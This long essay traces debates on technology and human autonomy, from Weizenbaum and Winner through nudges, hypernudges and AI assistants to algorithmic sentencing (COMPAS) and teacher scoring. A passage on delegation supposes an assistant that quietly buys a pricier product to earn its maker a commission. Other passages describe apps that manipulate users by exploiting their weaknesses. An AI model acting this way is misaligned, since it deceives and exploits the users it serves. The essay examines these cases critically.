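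The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Weizenbaum's book criticized, replied in a review the same year that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if they cured people. The two men disagree about what therapy is for. A man with insomnia may only want to sleep, and a program that helps him do so gives him what he wanted. A widow may want somebody to understand what she has lost, and she is deceived if a program merely makes her feel understood. Weizenbaum's argument is convincing for the widow but less so for the man, particularly if he knows he is using a program and would otherwise wait six months for a therapist.

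Weizenbaum also argued that computers had arrived just in time to save large American bureaucracies from having to change. Without computers, the growing paperwork of the welfare system might have forced the government to simplify the system or hand it to local communities. Making an office more efficient can therefore determine who runs it without any discussion.

### Winner's machines and bridges

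The political theorist Langdon Winner generalized this claim in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his cases is Cyrus McCormick II's harvesting-machine factory in Chicago, where McCormick installed new moulding machines in the 1880s that unskilled men could operate. By Winner's account, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to get rid of the skilled moulders and destroy their union. Efficiency alone therefore does not explain why he bought them.

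Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that really was efficient. It made tomatoes cheaper to produce, but only large farms could justify buying it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner doesn't think anyone plotted this. The researchers wanted to make tomatoes cheaper, and most of the growers who lost their business had no part in choosing that aim.

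Winner's most famous example, which is also his most doubtful, comes from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks and roads. According to Caro, Moses had the bridges over his Long Island parkways built too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers could not easily reach Jones Beach, the public beach he had created.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the story of Moses's low bridges rests on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who noticed the bridges decades later. American parkways banned buses and trucks almost everywhere, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. People could also reach the beaches by ordinary roads.

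The historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges, having always doubted the story, as he writes in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were substantially lower than those on other parkways of the time. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his average for the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. The difference between the parkways makes Caro's story more plausible, because a ban on buses doesn't explain why Moses built lower bridges than others who had the same ban. It doesn't prove what Moses intended, and the bridges alone could not have kept anyone off the beach.

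Winner's general claim holds whatever Moses's motive was. A parks commissioner could lift a ban on buses in an afternoon, but raising the bridges would take years and a lot of money. A designer's decision can thus be very hard to reverse, even though it affects people who had no say in it, many of whom will never use the thing designed. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) extend the discussion of the bridges to social media algorithms. A company can change an algorithm much faster than anyone can change a bridge, but the people affected may not notice.

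### Feenberg on what counts as efficient

If designers can build power relations into a machine, they can presumably build in different ones. Andrew Feenberg, a former student of Marcuse, defends this view in *Subversive Rationalization* (1992). He argues against two beliefs behind technological determinism: that technology develops along a single track and that society has to adapt to it.

He uses the early bicycle to argue against the idea that technology develops along a single track. The high-wheeler, with its large front wheel, was fast but unstable and suited sportsmen, while the safety bicycle, with wheels of equal size, was slower but safer and suited people who wanted transport. The two were on sale together for years, and efficiency alone could not have determined which one won. The high-wheeler looks like a clumsy early version only because the safety bicycle won and got all the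 later improvements.

His evidence that technology can adapt to society comes from nineteenth-century England. Factory owners said that industry needed child labour and long hours, and one member of parliament called regulation "a false principle of humanity". After the reformers won, children went to school and later came to work with more skill and discipline, and engineers began to design machines for such workers.

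Feenberg's best example is the steamboat boiler. Between 1816, when reformers first proposed safety rules in the United States, and 1852, when the rules took effect, exploding boilers killed or injured more than 5,000 people. Shipowners objected to the cost of safer designs and pointed out that passenger numbers kept rising. Once the law required improvements, accidents fell dramatically. Engineers eventually wrote the requirements into uniform standards, which Feenberg calls a technical code. Since then, engineers have looked for the cheapest boiler that meets the code. Leaving out a safety valve to save money is a crime, and engineers don't count the thickness of a boiler's walls as a cost of safety.

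In practice, a technical code is a side constraint on the engineer, who looks for efficiency only within it. Feenberg thinks a code can also protect workers' autonomy, by requiring production methods that let them use their intelligence. He argues that the assembly line counts as progress only where managers need to control people who have little stake in the output. A workers' cooperative whose members set their own pace might get more out of a different machine. In *Questioning Technology* he adds that technical disciplines ignore the social side of their own work when they pursue efficiency.

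Feenberg goes too far when he says that raising a standard changes the definition of the object and is not a trade-off. A thicker boiler takes more iron, however the boiler is defined. If engineers choose from a fixed set of designs, a new requirement either rules out the cheapest one or leaves it unchanged. His better argument is that the set grows. He admits that reform can reduce efficiency at first, but says that engineers usually find better designs.

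Suppose a steamboat ticket costs $10 with a dangerous boiler and $12 with a safe one. Twenty years later, a new design brings the safe ticket down to $8. If the same design advance would have let a dangerous boat charge $7, safety still costs $1, even though everyone pays less than before. The passengers are probably glad to pay it. The original $10 may also have been misleading, because it left out the burned passengers and the lost cargo. If those losses came to more than $2 a ticket, the safe boat was more efficient from the start, and the conflict between safety and efficiency came from a bad calculation.

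### Autonomy in the specification

In the 1990s the American researcher Batya Friedman began to develop value-sensitive design, a method for building values into software from the start. Designers who use it ask whom a system will affect, including people who never use it, such as patients whose records a hospital stores. They also ask which values are at stake and what those values mean. They study how people use the system and work out which technical features help or hinder each value, and they return to all these questions as the design changes. Friedman's workshop *User Autonomy* (1996) aimed to produce principles for protecting users' autonomy in future systems.

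In *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997), Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to programs that act on a user's behalf. Other researchers already judged such agents by competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed user autonomy as a further criterion. They did not place it above the others and accepted that designers may sometimes have good reason to limit it.

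Their framework identifies several features of an agent. One is capability, or whether the agent lets a user do what she has decided to do. A computer company once built a workstation for video calls without a simple switch for turning off the microphone, so users could not easily get a moment's privacy. Another is complexity, because a user who has to remember a long series of commands to stop her mail program from deleting something does not really control it.

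A user also needs to know how her software agent works. A mail filter might delete messages accurately by its own rule, but if she can't see the rule, she can't tell whether it matches her reasons for keeping a message. The maker can also undermine her autonomy by misdescribing the filter, for example by promising on the packaging that it never deletes mail from people she knows. And she must be able to change the filter easily, because her goals will change. If she starts looking for a job, she may want the recruiters' messages she used to throw away.

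None of this requires the user to control everything. She cares which messages reach her, but probably not how the program stores them. Designers therefore have to find out which decisions matter to users, and they can't do that by adding more settings. Work on current AI continues this approach. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, for example, treats how far an agent acts without its user as a deliberate design decision.

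### What design can and cannot remove

Sometimes a small design change removes nearly all of the conflict between autonomy and efficiency. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson describes an energy-saving system in an Apple building that switched off the lights on a Saturday while a father and his six-year-old daughter were still inside. A button that keeps the lights on for another hour would let people decide for themselves. It would waste very little electricity, because most of the saving comes from empty rooms.

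In other cases, the designer solves one problem by creating another. If a user must confirm each of the mail filter's 200 deletions a day, at three seconds each, she loses ten minutes and may as well sort the mail herself. If the filter keeps deleted messages in a folder for a month, she can check them when she likes and saves most of that time, but she may find an urgent message too late. Softimage, a maker of 3D animation software, put few restrictions on what users could do, which made its program fast and flexible but easier to crash. Some animators preferred the freedom, and others would have given up some of it for reliability. A setting that let each of them choose would please both groups, but the company would have more to build and test.

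Design helps least where autonomy depends on another person's attention. Better software could spare the caseworkers in the benefits office some paperwork, but a claimant who wants a person to listen still needs that person's time. The same is true of Weizenbaum's widow.

Someone also has to choose the values. Software designers in the 1990s discussed a program for teaching US Navy students to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps worked, and students who explored them understood the plant better. The Navy wanted everyone to learn one procedure, with good reason, since crews change often and people under stress make fewer mistakes with a fixed routine. But a student who knows only the routine may be helpless when a part breaks. Value-sensitive design brings out such disagreements but doesn't determine whose view should win, and in practice the client who pays for the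 software usually decides.

A client's interests can differ from the user's more than the Navy's differed from those of its students. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, point out that the programs people use to shop and find information are not designed to be neutral about what users choose. A shop that earns more when people buy more has little reason to make its recommendations easy to switch off.

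Feenberg wants democratic control over technical design, and the boiler laws show that voters can overrule an industry. Their control was limited, though, because the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the detailed code, which few voters could have judged. Consulting users beforehand is also limited, because they may not know what they will want from a new machine, and some of the people it affects may not be born yet.

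Designers can partly make up for this by leaving users room to change a product later. In the 1980s the French telephone company gave its subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, for looking things up in databases. Many used it mainly to chat anonymously with strangers, looking for company or sex. The company's engineers had not planned this use, but users could choose it because the terminal could send messages as well as receive them.

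## Nudges, personalised advice and chosen delegation, 2008–2025

Minitel subscribers found their own use for the terminal because it left them free to try things, but people often don't use such freedom. They keep the ringtone their phone came with, and many also accept the default in far more important choices. In *Nudge*, the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) proposed using this tendency to accept defaults for people's own good.

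### Carrots and pensions

Thaler and Sunstein imagine Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias in a city's schools. Without changing the menu, she can rearrange the food to raise or lower the children's consumption of many items by up to 25%. She has to put the food somewhere, so any arrangement will influence what they eat. Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose the one that makes the children better off.

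In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is set up that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be cheap and easy to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts, but banning junk food does not. They call their policy libertarian paternalism because it leaves people free to go their own way while steering them towards what would make them better off "as judged by themselves".

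Their main practical example is the American workplace pension known as a 401(k). Workers used to join by filling in a form, which many of them put aside. Under automatic enrolment, a worker is in the plan unless she opts out. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that made this change in 1998. Among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months, 37% took part under the old rule and 86% under the new one. Participation among black employees rose from 22% to 81%, and among white employees from 43% to 88%. (*Nudge* credits the study with higher figures, including 98% after three years, but none of the automatically enrolled workers had been there that long.)

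The default also affected how much people saved. The company set it at 3% of pay, and about three-quarters of the participants hired under the new rule left it there. The average participant's contribution fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Average saving across all these employees, including non-participants, still rose from about 2.7% to 3.8% because so many more people took part. But Madrian and Shea's figures suggest that about one new employee in eight would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate, usually a higher one. The default therefore seems to have lowered the savings of some people who would otherwise have chosen their own rate.

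Automatic enrolment has a smaller effect on saving in the long run. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared about 118,000 employees hired by nine companies shortly before or after the companies changed their rules. Automatic enrolment by itself raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Workers who had not been automatically enrolled gradually joined and raised their contributions, and people who changed jobs cashed out 42% of their balances. Some companies also increased contributions every year unless the worker objected, but in a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase. Workers evidently overrule defaults quite often, so defaults control them less than the early figures suggested, and also do less for their retirement.

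### Whether steering respects the chooser

Thaler and Sunstein give several reasons for thinking that a default respects choice. People can opt out by filling in one form, and ideally could do so with one click. An employer who doesn't enrol people has also set a default, so some influence is unavoidable. Thaler and Sunstein also accept Rawls's publicity principle, under which a government must not adopt a policy that it couldn't or wouldn't defend to its own citizens. An employer can announce automatic enrolment and explain the reasons for it. They think subliminal advertising is wrong even if the government announces it beforehand, because people cannot see it working and so cannot monitor it.

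Critics object that a default works best on people who don't think about it. A worker who never reads the form has not judged that the default of 3% is right for her. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who find it "alarmingly intrusive" to shape people's choices for their own benefit, to the extent that this reduces their control over their own evaluations. But Hausman and Welch add that a nudge arguably makes a choice no less the person's own if inertia or framing would have shaped it anyway.

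In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus thinks the argument from unavoidable influence proves little. Koralus points out that every old city has a layout, but many grew up without a planner. The fact that streets have to run somewhere doesn't give anyone permission to direct people along them. In the pension case, an employer could also require every worker to tick "yes" or "no". One company that did so raised participation by about 25 percentage points.

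Thaler and Sunstein reply that people often prefer not to choose. A diner who asks the waiter to pick a wine will be annoyed if he tells her to decide for herself. This is true, but the diner asked for help, unlike the worker with the pension form.

The standard of "better off" is also hard to apply. Thaler and Sunstein define it by what people would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that behavioural economists have found no stable ranking of options that could support this standard. If a child's lunch depends on where Carolyn puts the carrots, there may be no fact about what he would have eaten on his own, so nobody could check whether she gave him what he really wanted. This is a serious problem for someone deciding whether workers should save 3% or 6%. It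 matters less where nearly everyone would agree on reflection. For example, few people who can afford to save would knowingly turn down an employer's matching contribution.

### Conly's case for coercion

The American philosopher Sarah Conly agrees that nudges are manipulative, but she thinks governments should go further. In *Against Autonomy* (2012) she says nudges give us "the worst of both worlds", because they don't respect people's capacity to reason yet still leave them free to ruin their health.

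Conly starts with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. Almost anyone would pull his arm away, even if he refused to believe a warning, and it would be cruel to let him drink because it was his decision. He does not want to poison himself, so stopping him serves his own aim. Conly thinks many ordinary mistakes are of the same kind. Most smokers probably wish they did not smoke. They have heard the facts but don't vividly grasp what the disease would be like. Education and high prices had helped, yet about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise compulsory saving and limit personal debt.

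Conly answers the charge that paternalism is disrespectful by arguing that people respect autonomy because they see human beings as rational agents well suited to running their own lives. Psychologists have shown that in many situations this is false. Leaving people to suffer the results, in her view, treats them as if they deserved to fail. She notes that most people already accept prescriptions for medicines, because patients cannot judge drugs well even after a lot of reading. She also finds no clear line between a tax that makes smoking unaffordable and a ban. Her test for a paternalistic law is therefore whether its benefits to people outweigh its burdens, including psychological ones. She does not want a class of wise guardians to make these laws, since everyone is prone to the same errors of reasoning. A democratic government would make them, and they would bind its members too.

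If autonomy matters because it helps people reach their own aims, Conly's argument is hard to reject. The best replies come from Gerald Dworkin's review of her book *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He accepts the evidence that people are bad at choosing means, but doubts that lawmakers can identify their ends. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. A cancer patient may refuse chemotherapy to preserve her fertility. The American judge Robert Jackson kept working despite warnings that it would shorten his life. These people care about something else more than their health, so they are not making the antifreeze drinker's mistake.

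Conly can say that her test counts such people too. Suppose 70 out of 100 smokers wish they had never started and 30 are content. A ban might do more good than harm. But the 30 would lose something they want because of other people's mistake, and she could not tell them that the ban serves their own aims, as she could tell the antifreeze drinker. A register on which smokers could bar themselves from buying cigarettes would let the 30 keep buying them, though some of the 70 would never get round to signing it.

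Dworkin also objects to punishing people for imprudence. A reckless driver has put others at risk, which helps to justify making an example of him, whereas a motorcyclist without a helmet has mainly endangered himself. Conly would rather act against cigarette manufacturers than against smokers, but the state would then be jailing people for selling adults something they want. Dworkin admits that this objection at most rules out punishment. A government could still tax cigarettes, or require cars that won't start until the driver fastens his seat belt.

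Dworkin's deepest disagreement with Conly is about how to value liberty. Conly treats it as one good among others, to be promoted or traded off against the rest. Dworkin thinks people can also honour it, by declining to overrule a competent person even when overruling her would produce more good. In medicine, for example, competent patients may refuse any treatment, although doctors know that some of them will regret it. Conly could accept that this right should go if it does more harm than good, so the example does not refute her. But readers who find the right compelling have a reason not to let costs and benefits decide everything. However, Dworkin accepts that the state may sometimes stop people from making bad decisions.

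### Nudges that learn

Carolyn gives every child the same layout, and any parent can walk in and see it. Software can instead treat each user differently, and in 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for this kind of influence. *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* (Danaher 2019) describes a hypernudge as a highly personalised nudge that keeps adapting to the user and works below her conscious awareness. For example, a shopping app might detect that one customer buys when stocks seem to be running out and another when she is tired, and time its messages accordingly.

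Personalisation could make nudges better. Koralus cites research finding that warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who neither need nor like them. Sunstein has suggested that AI could fit each nudge to the person. Koralus replies that the public would then find it much harder to hold anyone to account. If everyone sees a different nudge, people have no common experience to complain about, except perhaps a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest". An inspector with access to the software could discover more, but ordinary citizens would lose the ability to check nudges for themselves, which the publicity principle was largely meant to protect.

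In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined online manipulation as the use of digital technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. Manipulation bypasses her judgment without her realising that there is anything to resist, whereas persuasion gives her reasons to examine and coercion is usually obvious to her.

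By this definition, the app that waits to make its offer until a customer is tired manipulates her, even if what she buys is good for her. An employer who openly announces automatic enrolment does not manipulate his workers, although he takes advantage of their inertia. Many cases fall in between. A customer may know, for example, that an app personalises its offers but not that it responds to her tiredness. One rough test is whether the influence would still work if it were explained. Most workers would probably stay in the pension plan after learning how defaults work, while the tired customer might well delete the app. The definition leaves out some worrying cases, such as a phone game that openly rewards people for playing every day but can still exploit a weakness.

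Danaher also worries about small decisions that add up. He borrows the idea of "micro-domination" from Tom O'Shea, who wrote about disabled people whose carers decide when they get up, eat and go outside. Each decision is too small to take to court, but together they control how the person lives. Software that picks someone's route, news and films might do the same, even if she has no complaint about any single choice.

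A sceptic can answer that people have always lived under such influences. Danaher himself mentions the Catholic Church, which once shaped many Europeans' choices from birth to death, and he thinks power over people's choices may be more divided today. He considers the software's speed and scale new, because people can learn to resist a pushy salesman but not a system that changes its approach faster than they can notice. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements. Koralus notes that some researchers have argued there is no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Personalised nudges may be stronger than the ones in those studies, but personalisation alone does not show that they are.

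### Choosing not to choose

People also hand over decisions deliberately. Samsung and IBM designed a washing machine that detects when detergent is running low and orders more. The owner no longer decides when to buy it, but Gal observes in *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice* that letting an algorithm choose is itself a choice. Sunstein similarly argues that nudges can increase autonomy by freeing people to concentrate on the decisions they care about most. A wealthy man who left his travel plans to a secretary did not seem to give up control of his life, and a digital assistant offers much the same service to people who can't afford a secretary.

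Delegation can even protect a person from her own impulses. Danaher wrote his paper using a program that blocked distracting websites. The program restricted him, but it served the desire he wanted to act on, so it helped him govern himself.

Still, choosing to delegate does not guarantee that a person keeps her autonomy, since Kant's church council also chose its unchangeable creed. Gal distinguishes between the reasons people value choice. If a person chooses for herself to get a good product cheaply, a better algorithm serves her purpose. If her choices also shape who she is and make her feel responsible for her life, she may lose something even when the algorithm chooses perfectly. Gal asks whether a person can still be the author of her life if she makes the main decisions and leaves the details to others.

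Danaher thinks an algorithm's help is most worth having when the goal matters and the person faces thousands of options. If the goal is minor and easy to reach without help, she gives up some independence for little benefit. This is nearly the opposite of the common advice to delegate small things and keep the big ones. Both can be right if the loss of independence depends on how much influence the provider gains. A machine that only orders detergent hardly reduces its owner's independence, but an assistant that runs a hundred errands gives its provider a great deal of information about her.

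Delegation is autonomous only if the user knows roughly how the software decides, as with Friedman and Nissenbaum's mail filter. Gal notes that users may have no idea how newer algorithms decide. The user must also be free to refuse. Some insurers offer cheaper cover to drivers who let software track them, and Danaher warns that once enough drivers accept, the others may face premiums so high that the offer becomes a threat.

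The user must also be able to take back a decision she has delegated. A cancel button is not enough if she would lose years of records, or if she has forgotten how to do the task herself. Because companies keep updating their software, her consent to one version may not cover later ones.

Finally, the agent has to be loyal to the user. Suppose an assistant can buy a detergent for $9 or an equally good one for $10, and the assistant's maker earns a $2 commission on the more expensive one. If the assistant always buys that one, the user loses $1 each time and will probably never notice. She consented to the arrangement and can cancel at any time, but nothing prompts her to. A legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, would help if someone other than the user could audit the purchases. Danaher doubts that competition will solve the problem, because many technology companies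 make their money by influencing customers for advertisers. He suggests favouring tools that follow the user's stated instructions over tools that predict what she wants. That would make disloyalty easier to detect, though some users would rather have good predictions than give instructions.

Even a loyal assistant can change how its user judges. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* distinguishes three kinds of technology: those that extend a person's abilities, those that give her finished answers to pick from, and those that act in her place. A pilot who uses autopilot can still fly, and an editor who learned to correct sentences before using Grammarly can still correct them, but someone who always picks from ready-made answers may never learn to work one out. Koralus adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. A person who delegates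 very widely may therefore have fewer firm preferences to check the assistant against.

### Koralus's tutor

Koralus thinks people face a dilemma as their options multiply and the stakes rise. Those who refuse help from AI may be overwhelmed and unable to act effectively, especially if their competitors accept it. Those who rely on it risk letting other people's priorities steer them, in a kind of "autocomplete for life".

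He is particularly concerned about people's ability to adapt. Like Mill, he worries that if one central system framed everyone's decisions, it would hide options that someone might otherwise have tried, and people would lose the experiments that correct mistakes. His example is pensions, where older company schemes required almost no planning from employees. That probably left employees less prepared when the schemes disappeared, and automatic enrolment might have the same effect. Choi and colleagues found that workers who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contributions faster. This fits his worry, but it does not show that automatic enrolment had made the other workers less capable.

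Koralus proposes AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student knows the main positions and faces the questions that matter, without trying to win him over to her own view. Koralus argues that this leaves the student in charge because a question can change his mind by his own standards, no matter who asks it. Suppose a student believes that knowledge is justified true belief, and his tutor asks whether a man knows the time if he reads it from a stopped watch that happens to be right. Most people conclude that he does not, and they revise their definition for a reason they accept.

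Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would stick to it whichever relevant questions came up. In his example, a man in a hurry uses a delivery app to order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and he would probably make the same choice after long reflection. A large banner showing what is most popular today might make him afraid of missing out, so that he orders something he wouldn't defend later. The banner removes no options and is easy to ignore, so it counts as a nudge, but it moves him away from equilibrium.

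Koralus asks people to respond only to the questions that come up, since nobody could examine every question about every meal. They can also arrange their surroundings so that the easy choice is usually one they would stand by, for example by stocking the fridge carefully and then eating whatever is in it. Koralus wants the AI to do something similar across many subjects, with its user owning and controlling it, keeping its records private and choosing which communities' questions it draws on.

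This deals fairly well with the danger of being overwhelmed, at least for people who have time to talk through their most important decisions. It is less successful against steering, because the assistant has to select the questions. Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving a secure job. Questions about her mortgage and pension may lead her to stay, while questions about what she would regret in old age may lead her to go. All of these questions are honest and relevant, and either conclusion would be her own, but she did not choose what to consider. Koralus admits that a tutor's opinions guide which questions the tutor raises. He relies on communities of truth-seekers to work out which questions matter, and on users to pick their communities. This spreads the power to choose questions among more people, but a user can easily pick a community that never asks the questions that user would rather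 avoid.

Steering by questions is still easier to resist than a hypernudge, since the user can see each question and ask a friend what is missing. It is harder for her to tell whether the assistant is honest. Koralus says that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and that the system itself must therefore seek the truth.

He argues for the design without testing it. He cites an experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories as an early sign that the design is feasible. But the researchers had instructed the AI to argue for a particular conclusion, which his tutor would not do. Researchers could test the design more closely by taking people who face the same kind of personal decision and randomly giving them a questioning assistant, one that recommends an answer, or no assistant. Some months later, they could present each person with the strongest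 objections to their decision and see who still stood by it. They could also check whether people with the questioning assistant made more similar choices than people without one. If they did so on a matter of personal values, that would suggest the questions were steering them.

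## People judged by algorithms: acceptable reasons and the right to a human decision, 2016–2026

A person whom a court or an employer uses software to judge is a decision-subject. Unlike the man ordering dinner through an app and the woman discussing her career with an AI tutor, a decision-subject usually can't opt out of the software, and often nobody has asked whether he agrees to its use. Two American court cases show what decision-subjects object to.

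### A risk score in Wisconsin

At about two o'clock one morning in February 2013, a man in a stolen car fired a shotgun twice into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He and Eric Loomis crashed the car into a snowbank and ran, but police soon caught them (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021, *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing*). Loomis said he had joined the other man only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving the car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped three charges that were more serious, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them.

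The judge received a report on Loomis that included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Northpointe designed it to help corrections staff choose treatment and supervision. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended for deciding whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, for a total of six years in prison and five under supervision after release.

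Loomis appealed. He could check the report's 21 answers about his past, such as that police had arrested him 12 times. But Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he couldn't see how the program had weighed those answers. He also objected that the scores described a group of similar offenders and not him, and that the formula used his gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could have argued against the scores, and that using gender made the predictions more accurate for both men and women. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) note.

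The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may consider the scores, but may not use them to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must include a warning that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about bias against minority offenders.

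It is hard to see how a judge could follow these rules and still use the score to choose between prison and probation. If the other evidence would support either sentence and a high score leads the judge to choose prison, the score has determined whether the offender goes to prison, which the court forbids. If the score never changes the decision in such a case, the judge has no reason to look at it until he comes to smaller matters, such as drug testing or how often the offender must report. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson was more worried that the court didn't understand the program. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the majority had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief explaining it.

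### Scores that no teacher could check

The Houston school district gave secret scores much more influence. From 2011 to 2015 it rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program licensed from the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The district classed teachers who scored below −2 as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. In three successive years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers in this group left.

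The judge in the teachers' lawsuit remarked that employers had long wanted to quantify performance, and cited Taylor's *Principles of Scientific Management*. Taylor's labourer Schmidt could have checked his output by counting his iron bars, but Houston's teachers had no such way to check their scores. They received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. SAS didn't show its calculations to them or to the district. Even the teachers' expert witness, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

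A teacher could also get a bad score by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will score below −2 in a given year even if nobody makes a mistake. And a teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the difference means nothing.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers pursue their claim that the procedure was unfair, because a teacher threatened with dismissal had no way to show that her performance score was wrong, however useful the scores were on average. He dismissed the claim that the scores were irrational, because the teachers' own expert had agreed that they were correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

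The district then settled and, according to the American Federation of Teachers' press release *Federal Suit Settlement*, agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they cannot independently test or challenge. This is a side constraint, since the agreement makes no exception for cases where secret scores would save money. But the district could satisfy it by finding a supplier that discloses its calculations, without having a person make the decision.

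### What people could reasonably endorse

Both cases are central to *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), a book by the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. They find the Loomis case puzzling because the sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the score did not harm Loomis. Rubel and colleagues think the use of COMPAS still wronged him, and they appeal to autonomy to explain why.

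The chapter *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* adds social conditions for autonomy to those of competence and authenticity. A person also needs relationships and opportunities that let her develop her values and act on them. In one example, an employer finds an employee so useful in her current job that he keeps promoting her colleagues instead. She comes to think that she would not have enjoyed management anyway. Nobody has coerced or deceived her, but her wishes aren't fully autonomous because she has fitted them to her limited opportunities.

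Some people will object to almost any rule, so respecting everyone's autonomy can't mean giving everyone a veto. Rubel, Castro and Pham therefore propose the reasonable endorsement test, which says that it is wrong to treat people in a certain way unless a principle they could all reasonably endorse permits it. A person can endorse a principle because it fits her own values, or because it is a fair rule for people who have to live together. For example, a bad teacher may hate losing her job but could still reasonably endorse a principle that lets schools dismiss bad teachers.

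Whether it is acceptable for software to judge people depends on how reliable it is, whether it judges them on matters for which they are responsible, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some groups more than others. The Houston scores do badly by these standards. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could end a teacher's career, though she was responsible for neither. Teachers in poor districts may also have been worse off. In Ohio, journalists found that average scores from the same system were two and a half times higher in districts where the median family income was above $35,000.

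COMPAS also does badly, at least for sentencing. Researchers associated with Northpointe found it accurate in about 68% of cases. Its questionnaire asks whether the defendant's parents separated and whether a parent had a drug problem, neither of which the defendant could have controlled. A sentence can also mean prison, the harshest punishment in Wisconsin.

The program's effect on different groups was the subject of a public dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that the scores were unbiased because Black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended at the same rate. Both can be true. In this invented example, 80% of defendants with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do, whichever group they belong to:

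| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a high score | 60 | 20 |
| Defendants with a low score | 40 | 80 |
| Defendants who do not reoffend | 44 | 68 |
| Of these, how many had a high score | 12 (27%) | 4 (6%) |

A high score indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups, as Northpointe said of COMPAS. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than four times as likely to get a high score. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, no formula can give scores the same meaning in both groups and also produce equal rates of false positives and false negatives. Rubel and his co-authors conclude that at least some defendants could not reasonably endorse the use of COMPAS in sentencing, because it adds to the disadvantages that Black defendants already face. They find its use for choosing treatment easier to accept,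 since a defendant has less to lose.

The four considerations can conflict. Nobody is responsible for being male, so using gender in a risk score seems to fail the second. Yet a formula that ignored gender would overestimate the risk women pose, and the book accepts the court's answer to Loomis on this point. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to decide how much extra accuracy, or benefit to others, justifies judging a man by something he cannot help.

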